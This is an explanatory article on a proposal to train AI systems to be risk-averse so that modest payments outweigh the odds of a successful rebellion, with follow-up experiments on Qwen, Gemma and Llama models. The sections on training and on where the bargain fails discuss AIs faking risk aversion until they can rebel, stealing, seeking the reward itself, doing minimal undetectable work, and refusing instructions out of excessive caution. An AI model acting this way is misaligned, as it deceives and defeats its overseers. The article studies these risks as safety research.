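They argue that this preference avoids much of the usual difficulty of specifying a reward. It is hard to tell whether an AI that has written millions of lines of code followed its instructions, but when a developer offers it two gambles with known odds, a short calculation shows which one it should take. Training also has room for error, since many wrong goals and many degrees of risk aversion would still leave the AI willing to accept a modest payment.

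### What cooperation would cost

The proposal recommends constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. As an example, it uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. Utility rises quickly at first but can never exceed 1. A wealth of $100 gives 0.63, and $1,000 gives 0.99995.

Suppose the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning a vast fortune and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The expected utility of rebelling is then almost exactly 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it expects to receive a promised payment x with a probability of 51 percent, because it does not fully trust people to pay. It prefers to cooperate when

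0.51 × [1 − exp(−0.01x)] > 0.5,

which means that x must exceed 100 × log(51), or about $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. An AI that maximized expected wealth would demand about 98 percent of the universe at the same odds.

In general, if p is the probability of payment and s is the probability that a rebellion succeeds, the payment must exceed (1/α) × log(p / (p − s)), where α is the degree of risk aversion (0.01 in the example). The table also shows a much milder degree of risk aversion.

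| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed at α = 0.01 | Payment needed at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.9 million |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.6 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, $394 is worth the same to it as a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying many times more than the minimum, since developers may misjudge the AI's attitude to risk or its trust in them. They also argue that future AIs may deserve fair pay.

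CARA has two features that could help caution last. The AI makes the same choices about a gamble however rich it is, so it does not become bolder as its payments accumulate. Repeating a gamble doesn't make it bolder either. It would take $4,000 for certain over a hundred coin flips that each pay $100 or nothing, even though the flips pay $5,000 in total on average and more than $4,000 about 97 percent of the time. Many other risk-averse agents would refuse one flip but accept a hundred, so they might act more boldly if they expected to face many similar choices.

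### Where the bargain fails

The main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that no sum will change the AI's decision if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs may reach this point. They hope that less powerful AIs, which can't rule out that an apparent opportunity to rebel is a test, would first accept payment to reveal their goals and help align their successors.

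Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because the AI then cares almost entirely about the probability of getting something. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. When its risk-aversion parameter α is 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so it cooperates. When α is above about 0.07, it tries to steal the $10.

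The utility function also has an upper bound but no lower bound. With α at 0.01, the AI would turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a one in 100 million chance of ending up $2,000 worse off. If it cared about human welfare in the same way, it might disobey any instruction that seemed to slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill note that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. They therefore advise against combining CARA with the unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare, and think CARA is better suited to an AI that follows instructions within fixed limits.

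### Teaching risk aversion during ordinary training

Developers could train an AI on a series of small gambles with real money and reward choices that fit CARA. But most of its training would consist of other tasks, and it might learn a different attitude to risk from them. Training on those tasks, whether later or at the same time, could undo the effects of the cautious training, as in the DPO experiment.

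Thornley and MacAskill propose to avoid this by paying the AI during its ordinary reinforcement learning. For a task with a single reward r, the payment is

−(1/α) × log(1 − k × r),

where k sets the scale of the payments. This makes the utility of the payment equal to k × r, so the behaviour with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility. With α at 0.01 and k at 0.5, a reward of 1 comes with $69.31 and a reward of 0.5 with $28.77. Training treats a certain reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0 as equally good. In money, the gamble averages $34.66, so an AI that is indifferent between the two is giving up almost $6 on average to avoid the risk.

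This method can teach risk aversion only when more than two outcomes are possible. If a task can only succeed or fail, every AI should maximize the chance of success, whatever its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the AI bet on its own success in such cases.

An AI could seek the training reward itself and ignore the money. It would behave in training just like a risk-averse AI that wanted the money, so developers could not tell from the rewards which preference it had learned. An AI that already had ambitious goals and understood its situation could also pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real chance to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it becomes capable of pretending.

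### From small sums to enormous ones

Developers can afford to offer an AI only small real gambles, and they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned from small gambles extends to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B to follow the utility function above in written choices with prizes of up to $100. They then had it choose between a likelier, smaller prize, labelled "Cooperate", and a less likely but vastly larger one, labelled "Rebel". The largest prizes were 98 orders of magnitude above those in training, and the researchers told the model in the prompt to treat them as standing for correspondingly large amounts of real resources.

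The researchers compared four methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 1,000 worked answers. Tie training replaced 300 of these with questions in which two or three options were equally good. DPO trained the model to prefer the risk-averse answer in each of 600 pairs, where the other answer maximized expected money. Activation steering shifted the model's internal signals in a risk-averse direction as it answered, without changing its weights.

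| Method | "Cooperate" choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
| Tie training | 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in larger and smaller Qwen models and in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. A reward model they trained on the same task scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternative in 99.6 percent of pairs, which suggests that a model can recognize the right choice more reliably than it can make it.

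A rate of 70 percent is far too low for a safeguard. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and declined each with 70 percent probability, it would decline all ten less than 3 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues agree that the effect is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

The test is also easier than its range of 98 orders of magnitude suggests. Under the target utility function, every prize above about $1,000 is worth almost the same, so a model that has learned to prefer the likelier of two large prizes can ignore their size. The change from a written question to a real opportunity may matter more, but the experiment did not test that change or a model with a harmful goal of its own.

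Models without this training are much less averse to risk than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Qwen3 8B valued gambles at within 4 percent of their average payoff, from $10 up to $10 million. Four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued gambles at about 5 percent below the average at the lowest stakes and about 15 percent (about $1.5 million) below it at $10 million. By comparison, an AI with an α of 0.01 would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at only $69, and one with an α of 0.000001 would value it at about $693,000. The frontier models' shift is in the safer direction, but it means that a model's attitude to risk in small tests may not match its attitude in large decisions.

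### Training a cautious character

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up experiment, tested whether training on a general description of a cautious character would carry over better than training on worked gambles. The researchers wrote short first-person descriptions, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of a model answered with the description in its prompt, and the researchers trained a second copy to match it without the description. The training situations were open-ended and excluded menus of gambles with numerical odds. Thornley co-authored both this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues.

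They tried twelve versions of the description on each of four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, then changed the form of the test, for example by having a model express its choice by using a tool or dividing a budget instead of picking from a menu. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on worked gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles did as well or better. The comparison is somewhat biased towards character training, because selecting the best of twelve versions inflates its score, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

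Models trained on gambles often committed the whole budget to the risky option when they were no longer given a menu of options. This suggests that they had partly learned the format of the questions instead of a general preference. After character training, the larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a good gamble. All four character-trained models also expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones. This change was unintended, and Dhoot and colleagues recommend checking for such side effects.

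### Work that requires taking risks

Critics object that much useful work requires taking risks with resources. An AI that manages a large company has to invest in projects that may fail, and one that leads research has to fund uncertain ideas. An AI that strongly prefers small, certain gains may do this work badly.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be averse to risk only with its own resources. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, and funds design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. A company could do the same with its AI by reusing the payment formula from training, with profit in place of reward. If it pays the AI $28.77 for meeting half of a profit target and $69.31 for meeting all of it, the AI is indifferent between meeting half the target for certain and having an even chance of meeting all or none of it. An owner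 who cares only about expected profit would be indifferent too.

This reply assumes the company can measure the result. The quality of AI safety research is harder to measure than profit, and an AI that works for payment has no reason to do better than its employer can detect. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, criticism from other AIs, and delaying payment until people can judge the work. If the AI has a 50 percent chance of rebelling successfully, would lose that chance by doing good safety research, and thinks it has a 51 percent chance of being paid in five years, the company has to promise it about $633 instead of $393.

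Even when payment comes later, people still have to judge the AI's work accurately. The AI will do good work only if it thinks it is more likely to be paid for good work than to either be paid for bad work or use bad work to rebel successfully. If people still could not tell good research from bad after five years, the AI could expect the same payment for either.

Some critics also worry that a cautious AI would wait to rebel until it was almost certain to succeed. An AI that is certain of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997 at an α of 0.01, so it would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97 percent. A bolder AI might try earlier and fail, and its failed attempt could do more to persuade governments to act than an AI that reveals its goals in a laboratory for a fee. Defenders of the proposal answer that relying on such a warning is too dangerous, because an AI bold enough to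 provide it might succeed. They would rather pay a cautious AI to expose its goals. For example, they could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spends the money on something else.
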